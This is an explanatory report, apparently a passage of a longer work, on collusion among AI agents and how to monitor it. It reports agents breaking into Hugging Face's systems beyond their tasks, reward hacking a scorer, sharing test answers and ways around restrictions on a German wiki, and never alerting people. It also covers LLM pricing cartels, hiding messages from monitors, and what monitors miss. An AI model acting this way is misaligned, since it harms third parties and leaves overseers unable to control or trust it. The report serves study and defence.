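In the public goods games, OpenAI's older reasoning models often kept their tokens and left others to contribute. Wijk and colleagues noticed no comparable free-riding on the board, where agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. But unlike a contributed token, shared information stays with the agent that shared it. The agents on the board were also mostly copies of one model with a common goal. Their sharing is therefore weak evidence that agents A and B would give each other computing time.

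The investigators found only a few explicit trades, such as an offer to monitor another agent's program in return for the same service. Agents had little need to bargain when they expected everyone to benefit from the same discovery.

### Why agents joined the attack, and why some refused

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. An analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent more than one label.

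| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

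The analysis agent judged that about 60 percent of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. An agent's chain of thought may also leave out some of what influenced it, so the figure of 21 could understate how much agents cared about their peers.

Nearly all the agents that joined thought they might gain something for their own task. The high rate of joining also looks like extreme conformity, especially compared with Soffer and colleagues' tests, in which models rarely followed a wrong majority. Both explanations can be true at once. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

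Many agents expressed similar doubts and continued anyway. A few refused. One decided a peer's activity was malicious and that it should stay out of it. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and left, and reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

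Agents could also persuade one another to stop. One realised it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea for that reason, and the first agent dropped it.

The agent that vetoed the email used the name 38148C. An agent with that name had also found the credentials that helped start the attack on Hugging Face. If they were the same agent, it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's systems. The board's procedure for objections worked, but it could only stop behaviour that some agent was willing to oppose.

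### How OpenAI explains it

OpenAI blames a combination of causes. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer were an example. The company also blames impossible tasks, habits carried over from training, and agents adopting goals from their peers.

There is fairly strong evidence that impossible tasks played a role in drawing agents to the board. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to take part. Hard tasks may have pushed agents to cheat, or may just have kept them working long enough to find the board. Either way, letting agents report that a task is impossible and stop would probably have kept many of them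 off the board.

The board was also less spontaneous than it appears. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trains its models to work with other agents through an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised other channels, and sometimes earned rewards for doing so. Typically, an agent left a note for itself or tested a shared system, and others found the note and realised they weren't alone. On 12 May, for example, an agent that needed a missing file left a message asking others to upload it.

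OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, but agents built another within days. They no longer had the old messages, but their model had trained while the earlier board existed and could have kept the habit of looking for other agents.

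This makes it hard to tell which customs the agents invented in July and which they had learned earlier. The reasoning about mailboxes and signatures suggests that at least some were new. OpenAI could test its explanation by training a similar model without multi-agent tasks and checking whether that model's agents still look for one another.

In the clearest example of an adopted goal, an agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that this would go beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more right than it did to approve the attack.

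Wijk and colleagues note that training to collaborate may have led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions, but did not investigate this. An agent in a federation would need to distinguish between the arbiter's rulings, its peers' requests and its owner's commands. If all three reach it as text in the same channel, it could easily confuse them.

### A separate board on a German wiki

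Other OpenAI agents had already used a public website in a similar way. Reuters reported that researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August. Most of it was on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had been mostly inactive for years. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. There could be more or fewer agents than names, because an agent can change its name and two agents can choose the same one.

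A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison shows that agents began posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

The agents seem to have been answering timed questions that required them to look things up online. They typically had about 15 minutes for the first question and only about a minute for each later one, with a long break in between. Many received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found those answers beforehand had a big advantage. The agents asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

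Their names often combined a word about their task with a date, apparently because each agent had received a different date as the current one. When a moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup whose name started with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. The agents on the July board used "zz" for a different reason, to get to the top of a list, so an observer who saw only the names might wrongly conclude that one group had copied the other.

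The researchers infer that these were OpenAI's internal agents. Many gave themselves names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5 percent of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages often read a page within minutes of an edit. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI's offices began the day before the activity stopped. No single clue is conclusive, since anyone can choose a name and many companies use Microsoft's cloud, but together they are strong evidence.

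OpenAI has since confirmed the incident, but only after the Reuters report (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated.

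The researchers agree that the two groups were probably separate. However, they have only the public posts, not the agents' reasoning, so they know much less about motives than Wijk and colleagues do. They can't tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. The posts show agents exchanging answers, but not whether the agents wanted to help their peers or just hoped to get something back.

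Volunteers have since looked for similar activity elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they have found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds are only a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. OpenAI has acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki, and it has promised a framework for disclosing similar events. The volunteers can read the posts on the other sites, but in most cases they don't know which company ran the agents.

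## When does cooperation between agents become collusion?

Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on whom it harms, which may not be clear from the messages alone. The agents on the German wiki, for example, shared answers with one another. If OpenAI was using the questions to measure what each agent could do alone, the sharing ruined the measurement. The same messages would have been good teamwork if OpenAI had asked the agents to answer as many questions as they could together.

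### Who loses, and what the agents did

Agents A and B harm the company that owns them when they jointly exaggerate their needs. But if two shops' pricing agents agree to keep prices high, the shops gain at their customers' expense. An operator who judged agents only by how well they served their owners would penalise the first pair and reward the second.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate or make an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which they only watch and match one another's moves. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts communication through a side channel with the use of public market information alone. Copies of one model can also behave alike without responding to one another. This isn't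 collusion, because the copies aren't cooperating, but customers may pay as much as they would under collusion.

Suppose three agents sell the same product, which costs each of them 10, and all three charge 15 for a month.

| | Why each agent charges 15 | What the others do if one agent cuts its price to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | They settled on it in messages | Complain, or punish the cut as agreed |
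| Tacit coordination | Each expects a cut to start a price war | Cut their own prices, then perhaps return to 15 |
| Parallel behaviour | The model they share adds half to the cost | Stay at 15 |

A customer sees the same three prices in each case. An operator could learn more by making one agent cut its price, but a matching cut from the others wouldn't prove coordination, because ordinary competitors also match cuts. A better sign of coordination is that the others respond more harshly than their immediate profit justifies and later return to a price of 15. The operator could also hide the agents' prices from one another. This should weaken tacit coordination but have no effect on agents that were already ignoring one another.

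### When high prices can last

Suppose the three sellers have 30 customers a day, who buy from the cheapest seller and split evenly if prices are equal. At a price of 15, each seller earns 5 on each of ten sales, or 50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 30 customers and earns almost 150. The next day, the others respond by starting a permanent price war, in which all three sell at cost and earn nothing.

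Let d be the discount factor, or how much a unit of profit tomorrow is worth today. It has the same effect as the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so keeping the price at 15 is worth 50/(1 − d), while undercutting is worth 150. The high price can therefore last if 50/(1 − d) is at least 150, which means d is at least two thirds.

With n equal sellers, each gets 1/n of the joint profit for as long as they cooperate, or all of it once by undercutting. The general condition is

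d ≥ 1 − 1/n,

or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. More sellers make collusion harder because each gets a smaller share from cooperating, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

This assumes that the others always notice a cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse two sellers who notice one with probability ρ. Extending their formula to n sellers of an identical product gives

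d ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ).

If three sellers notice only half of all price cuts, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8. If they never notice, it reaches 1, and the threat of a price war no longer deters anyone. A public record of prices therefore helps cartel members catch each other's price cuts. In the computing example, the scheduler's record could help A and B check that each is keeping to a secret deal, so the operator may want to keep the full record away from the agents.

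Fast responses make collusion easier, since an undercutter keeps its extra sales only until the others respond. If the others take L days, the condition becomes dᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers need a daily d of at least 0.94 if they respond after a week, but almost any d above zero is enough if they respond within an hour. Software can check and change prices far more often than shop staff can, so it removes slow responses, one of the usual obstacles to collusion.

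Sellers of slightly different products also find it easier to sustain high prices, because an undercutter can't take every customer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market with four such sellers. If one cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price of 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round. If a price war then reduces its profit to 0.08 in every later round, the seller should avoid this cut when d is at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54. With four sellers of identical products, the threshold would be 0.75.

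The condition doesn't predict which price will arise. In the example with identical products, the same threshold applies to every price above cost up to the monopoly price.

### From learning programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to keep prices high with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. The programs repeatedly set prices for competing products using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. After long training, they charged more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

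Abada and Lambin challenged this finding in 2023, arguing that such programs can appear to collude because they haven't experimented enough. A program that stops trying low prices too early may never learn that they would be profitable. But evidence also comes from real markets, where Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that profit margins on German petrol rose when two local competitors both adopted pricing software, though not when only one did.

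*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the learning programs with language models, which don't need lengthy training in each market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Before each round, an agent read up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

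Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each, and the agents charged more than the competitive price under both. One prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales. Prices were higher under the first prompt, and profits were close to what a monopolist would earn. A shop owner could easily write a similar prompt without expecting this result. Asking the model would not have revealed the risk either, since GPT-4's reply to the researchers was that it would not lead a user to collude.

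To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Avoiding a price war was therefore one reason prices stayed high, but the effect is too small to be the only one.

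The agents responded only weakly to price cuts. Under the more collusive prompt, a cut of 1 by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 0.10 by the agent in the next round. This is a much milder threat than the permanent price war in the theory. Fish and colleagues have since found that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

### Replications and challenges

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profitability prompt again led to higher prices, but the agents sustained them less successfully. With that prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, prices averaged below the competitive price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that all three proprietary models it tested charged more than the competitive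 price, with either two or three sellers.

Keppo and colleagues tested whether patience matters in practice, using a small open model and ten runs for each condition. Two agents instructed to value future profits charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. When one was instructed to care only about current profit, the markup fell to 10 percent, and when both were, it was about zero. When both agents were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices, the markup was 7 percent. These results point in the direction the theory predicts.

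The results for larger groups are harder to interpret. Three patient agents charged 2.00 on average, more than the 1.80 that two charged. Four charged 1.63. Five had not settled on a price after 1,000 rounds, when the lowest price among them averaged 1.51. That was still about 15 percent above the competitive price, which in this market falls to about 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with five sellers. They put the five sellers' price only 3 percent above the competitive level because they compare every group with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

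The software around a model can also determine whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents that sold identical products, where competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that read the full history of their own and their rivals' prices before choosing one price each round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and updated every 25 rounds, each time choosing how often to charge each possible price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

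### Collusion or sameness?

In Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed in each market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they could also talk over a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent had already warned in round 1 that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and said it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". Dividing the market is also a form of collusion, as in Lin and colleagues' Cournot study, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

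Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are much weaker evidence than a written agreement. If the products are interchangeable, competition also leads sellers with equal costs to charge the same price, close to that cost. Anthropic doesn't report how the agents responded when one of them undercut the rest, or how high the prices were. With a wholesale cost of 10, customers would benefit if the agents matched at 10.01 but not at 15.

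Even identical high prices could come from agents thinking alike. Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning kept to a minimum, in markets where all four sellers used the same model. The agents couldn't communicate but saw the last 20 rounds of prices. Each market lasted 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, a captured gain of 0 percent means sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100 percent means they earned the monopoly profit.

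| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Gain captured | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | None |

Every Claude agent opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini agent at exactly 3.00. They had not yet seen any prices, so their prices matched only because the agents were alike. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the agents stayed at 3.00 permanently. This price was so high that they lost many customers, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a cartel maximizing its profit would have charged less.

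Measuring collusion by profit alone can be misleading. GPT-5 nano's low profits look like the result of competition, but its customers paid more on average than a monopolist would have charged.

Sameness doesn't explain everything, though. During the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents cut their prices after about half of all new undercuts, so they were responding to their rivals. Later, Claude did so after only 18 percent of new undercuts, and Gemini after 22 percent. High prices lasted because the agents mostly stopped adjusting them, and there was little sign of the punishment that the theory relies on.

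Markets with two Claude and two Gemini agents also captured 92 percent of the possible gain, more than markets with only one of the models, although the two models opened at different prices. Agents evidently don't need to be copies of each other to keep prices high. Anthropic's second result could reflect tacit coordination, the agents being copies of the same model, or possibly ordinary competition. Replacing some of the agents with other models or hiding the listings board would help distinguish these explanations.

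### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

These experiments use sellers in a market, and none includes a common arbiter. But a federation has several features that Idowu and colleagues associate with lasting collusion among people: a small group deals with one another repeatedly, members can often see what the others do, and outsiders can't easily join. Idowu and colleagues also review how governments deal with human cartels and suggest equivalents for AI agents. Most of these have not yet been tested on language-model agents.

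| Measure | Human example | Possible version for agents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans from public contracts | Lower scores, fewer tools or exclusion | Working out which agent is responsible |
| Leniency | The first cartel member to confess avoids a fine | The first agent to hand over its records avoids a penalty | Agents may take turns colluding and confessing |
| Whistleblowing | Rewards and protection for informants | A bounty for agents that report others | False reports, and claims that are hard to check |
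| Audit | Statistical checks for suspicious bids | Random checks, or replaying a run with messages removed | Similar agents can look coordinated |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Hidden or delayed prices, and new agents | Agents lose information they could use well |
| Governance | Outside observers and staff rotation | Independent reviewers and rotating overseers | Too many interactions for people to review |

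Leniency policies give each cartel member a reason to confess before the others do. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

The same offer of immunity may be less tempting to agents that expect to keep colluding. Suppose A and B each gain 20 credits a day by exaggerating their needs, and each has a 10 percent chance per day of a 60-credit fine. Each expects to keep 20 − 6 = 14 credits a day. Confessing saves A an expected 6 credits in fines today but ends a scheme that would bring in 14 tomorrow. A does better by staying silent unless it expects B to confess or the operator adds a reward. If the reward is too large, A and B can profit by starting schemes just to report them.

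In 2023, Banerjee proposed a revenue guarantee for pricing agents. It goes to the first agent to abandon a high price, and pays out only if the others punish that agent with price cuts of their own. The threat of a price war then no longer deters agents from cutting prices. If the scheme works as intended, agents rush to cut their prices and the operator never has to pay.

Market designers try to prevent collusion. In an open auction, bidders can signal their intentions and punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can notice and respond. The European Commission applied similar reasoning to container shipping companies that publicly announced future price rises, and made them stop publishing intended prices they were not committed to. A public listings board like the one in Anthropic's game gives agents the same kind of information.

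Idowu and colleagues also recommend using agents built on different models. Lee's results suggest that this works only with some combinations. Markets with one agent from each of the four developers captured 2 percent of the possible gain on average, whereas combining Claude and Gemini made collusion worse. The evidence for any particular pairing is weak, because no individual effect remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

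Garra tested three measures. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding another seller that behaved randomly had the largest effect. The governance graph of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also worked better than a prohibition in the prompt, so both experiments suggest that changing what agents gain works better than telling them what not to do. The form of the penalty may matter too. In a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, a fixed fine doesn't change an established cartel's price, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

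Before punishing anyone, an operator has to decide who is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pulled prices up, but DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. The operator could penalize Gemini for leading the price rise or DeepSeek for profiting from it. If the price was high because the agents were similar, the developer's training may be the cause, and perhaps none of the agents' owners intended or noticed it.

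Agents that can change their names or be reset are hard to penalise for collusion, as they are for any other offence, and offering them leniency has little effect. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer could slightly alter a banned model and release it again, so the operator would have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

Strict measures can also prevent useful cooperation. If the operator stops A and B from exchanging messages, they can't use messages to coordinate exaggerated requests, but they also can't agree that A will use the morning and B the afternoon. The operator could let them discuss times but have each submit the amount it needs without the other seeing it. They might still slip an amount into a message about times, and researchers have shown in laboratory tests that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

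## What can a monitor learn from agents' messages and actions?

If A and B can hide a deal in ordinary-looking text, reading their messages won't always reveal it. A monitor can also read the agents' chains of thought, check what they did, and look for patterns across the group. Suppose the operator suspects A and B of jointly exaggerating how much computing time they need.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
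|---|---|---|
| Messages | A and B agree to ask for more than they need | Whether they kept to the deal, or made others on a channel the monitor doesn't know about |
| Chains of thought | Why A asked for 70 units | Reasons that A didn't write down |
| Actions | A asks for 70 units every day and uses 40 | Whether A cheated or just planned badly |
| Group statistics | Their requests rise and fall together | Whether they coordinate or respond to the same deadlines |

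A monitor has to find agents' messages before it can use them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to one another by creating folders in a software store that held about 20 million entries. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1.2 million of these entries belonged to the agents' message board. Most of those were fragments of files, and only about 63,000 were individual messages. A monitor that read only the company's official communication tool would have seen none of them. Once someone had found the board, simple text searches could sort about 93 percent of its entries by type, because the agents had to write in a way strangers would understand.

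### Measuring collusion against a shared goal

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) compares what agents tell one another with what they then do. Its tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent controls some of the choices and a formula scores the combined result. The agents talk for several rounds before choosing.

In one version, modelled on the office software Jira, agents with different skills divide up programming jobs, each taking at most one. The group's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs it completes, and falls when agents take jobs that don't suit them or when two agents take the same job. The other versions involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

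A coalition is a subset of agents that coordinate their choices. It colludes by at least an amount Δ if

F(normal result) − F(result with the coalition) ≥ Δ.

This measures the harm to the group but not who gained. For that, Nakamura and colleagues use regret, which is the reward an agent missed by choosing badly:

regret = best reward the agent could have earned, given the others' choices − reward it earned

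coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose agents A, B, C and D choose from six jobs. A and B privately agree on which jobs they want, then recommend poor ones to C and D to keep them from competing. C and D follow this advice, although two better jobs are still open.

| Agent | Reward earned | Best reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
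| A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 4 for C and D, so the coalition's advantage is 3.5. If C and D had taken the two open jobs, the group would have earned 31 instead of 23, so the group's loss is 8.

An advantage doesn't prove collusion, because A and B might be better at choosing. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each run with one in which the same agents do the same task without a private channel.

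The measure can also miss unfairness. Suppose A and B take the two best jobs and leave C and D to choose from the rest. C and D have no regret as long as they pick the best jobs that remain. The coalition's advantage is zero, even if A and B earn 9 each and C and D earn 3 each. In a federation, this could happen every day, so the operator would also need to check who gets the best jobs over a month.

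Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge the agents' messages. It rated each conversation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central), and they averaged its answers to three differently worded questions. Three people also rated 36 of the conversations. Overall, the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another, but 36 conversations are too few to rule out a substantial difference. On whether agents tried to tamper with decisions made in other channels, the judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.42 with the people's consensus, compared with 0.66 for an individual person.

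### When talk and actions disagree

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The judge's rating rose by 0.51 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect.

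The paper also reports that 11 of 19 models (58 percent) gained an advantage from the private channel, which is about what chance would produce. In a longer test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was statistically significant, but the researchers chose that model because it had already shown a large effect.

Even the suspicious talk may have been mostly innocent. In one example from the paper, an agent privately claims a job and suggests that its partner take another so they don't duplicate work. A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary agents start colluding as soon as they can talk in private.

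When the researchers instead told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. The judge's rating also rose by at least one point for 15 models. But the models whose talk became more suspicious weren't reliably the ones that gained more.

Agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, colluded only "on paper". They planned in their messages to favour themselves, but often didn't choose the jobs that would have done so. They gained little even when they could choose first, so the small gains weren't due to rivals taking the good jobs before them. A monitor that read only their messages would have wrongly reported that the collusion had succeeded. The messages would still be a useful warning, since a more capable model might carry out the same plan.

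Collusion can also leave little trace in messages. The judge's ratings may partly depend on how much agents write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote long messages with many offers to coordinate, and its rating rose when it had a private channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short statements about which job it would take, and its rating didn't change.

A group's total score can hide collusion too. In the hospital task, one agent distributed supplies among the departments. Coalitions that included this agent could benefit themselves while the group's overall loss stayed at its normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 only when these coalitions set out to damage the group. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful, which is a reason to monitor most closely the agents that control scarce resources.

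In the meeting task, several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but it did much less damage to the schedule than to their beliefs. Checking such claims against shared records and auditing the private channel each significantly reduced collusion.

Colosseum's method would be harder to apply to a federation because it needs one score for the whole group. The agents in a federation have separate goals, so the operator would have to decide how much a unit of computing time is worth to the company when each agent uses it. Colosseum's tasks also last only one round, and its auditor already knows which agents might be colluding. An operator who didn't know which agents to suspect would have to check every pair, and ten agents form 45 pairs. If a test wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent pairs, checking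 all 45 would produce about two false accusations even when no agents are colluding.

### Coordination or a common cause?

If two agents' requests for computing time rise and fall together, the agents might have a secret deal, but they might also have the same deadlines or run on the same model.

The operator can test this by running the federation several times with the same deadlines and comparing A's requests in one run with B's requests in another, since those two agents never met. If the correlation is 0.8 within runs and 0.75 across them, the deadlines or the shared model explain most of the pattern. If it is only 0.2 across runs, something within each run probably links the two agents. That could still be an event that both noticed, such as a brief outage, so the operator should keep outside conditions as similar as possible.

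In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl used a related approach to study a guessing game. Each agent chose a number without seeing the others' choices, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all lowered their numbers when the total was too high, they would overshoot. To coordinate, they had to respond differently from one another, for example with some agents changing their numbers while others kept theirs the same.

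Riedl measured synergy, the information about the future that agents' choices reveal jointly but no single agent's choice reveals. As an extreme example, suppose A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to work in the morning, and C works the next day only if their decisions differ. An observer who sees only one of their decisions learns nothing about what C will do, but an observer who sees both can predict it perfectly.

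He also shuffled the data to break the links between agents and checked which patterns disappeared. Groups without special instructions showed synergy over time but little sign of working towards the target together. When each agent had its own persona and was told to think about what the others might do, the agents took on complementary roles.

These tests can detect coordination but not its purpose, and none of Riedl's agents had a reason to collude. Two agents that share work well could produce the same statistics as two that cheat their owner together, so the operator would need messages, chains of thought or a measure of harm to tell them apart.

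Researchers were comparing agents with one another to detect failures long before language models. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), by Gal Kaminka and Milind Tambe, describes a monitor for teams of software agents. It inferred each agent's plan from its behaviour, then checked whether the team members' plans agreed. If one simulated helicopter flew on while the others landed to wait, the monitor could detect that at least one helicopter had the wrong plan, without information about which plan was right.

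Kaminka and Tambe found that a simple method, in which agents watched only a few key teammates, could detect all such failures without false alarms. A central monitor had to watch every agent and still had to accept either some false alarms or some missed failures. Their method detects disagreement between agents, so it would help a federation much more with miscoordination than with collusion, where the agents follow the same plan.

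### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 episodes of agent activity, of which 1 percent involve collusion. If it catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it raises 585 alarms, of which 495 are false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
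| No collusion | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 percent. The monitor is usually right about any single episode, but innocent episodes are so common that its false alarms outnumber its correct ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of innocent episodes, about 65 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A second check can also help. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. If the operator investigates only the episodes that both checks flag, about 106 remain, and 81 of them involve collusion. But the gain disappears if both checks make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might. Requiring both messages and actions to look suspicious would also miss the cases in Colosseum where only one of them did.

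A catch rate of 90 percent may also be optimistic. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that, when set to raise few false alarms, most monitors missed more than half of the successful first contacts between would-be colluders.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's incident is a test of monitoring outside the laboratory, and the company had several chances to detect the agents' activity before July 19.

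| Date in 2026 | What staff or their tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response still didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the security test and its improvised board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
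| July 4–5 | The software store crashed under heavy agent activity | Staff rebuilt it, which also erased the board, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

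The alert that exposed the agents came about eight weeks after the first sighting of a board, 11 days after agents had built the new board and three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

People had noticed what mattered, but the information didn't reach those who needed it. On June 27, responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board. When staff repaired the store in July, they seem to have treated the problem as a software flaw. They closed the route the agents had used, but the same model was still running and soon found another.

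The July 19 alert was about the agents' actions. OpenAI's technical report says the June 27 alert was also about network activity rather than the agents' messages. Such alerts can show that a system is behaving strangely before anyone knows why. But the July 19 alert came only after the agents had reached sensitive systems, and a monitor reading the board would have discovered their plans much earlier.

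OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alarms to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had rated the June 27 alert as severe, this rule would have required them to justify letting the test continue. The company is also building tools to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

A strict rule like this needs a monitor that raises few false alarms. If staff spent 30 minutes on each of the 585 alarms in the earlier example, the work would take more than 290 hours, most of them spent on innocent episodes. Staff might start dismissing alarms too quickly.

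### Would reading the agents' reasoning have caught them?

OpenAI already monitored chains of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but it didn't run these monitors on the security tests in which agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

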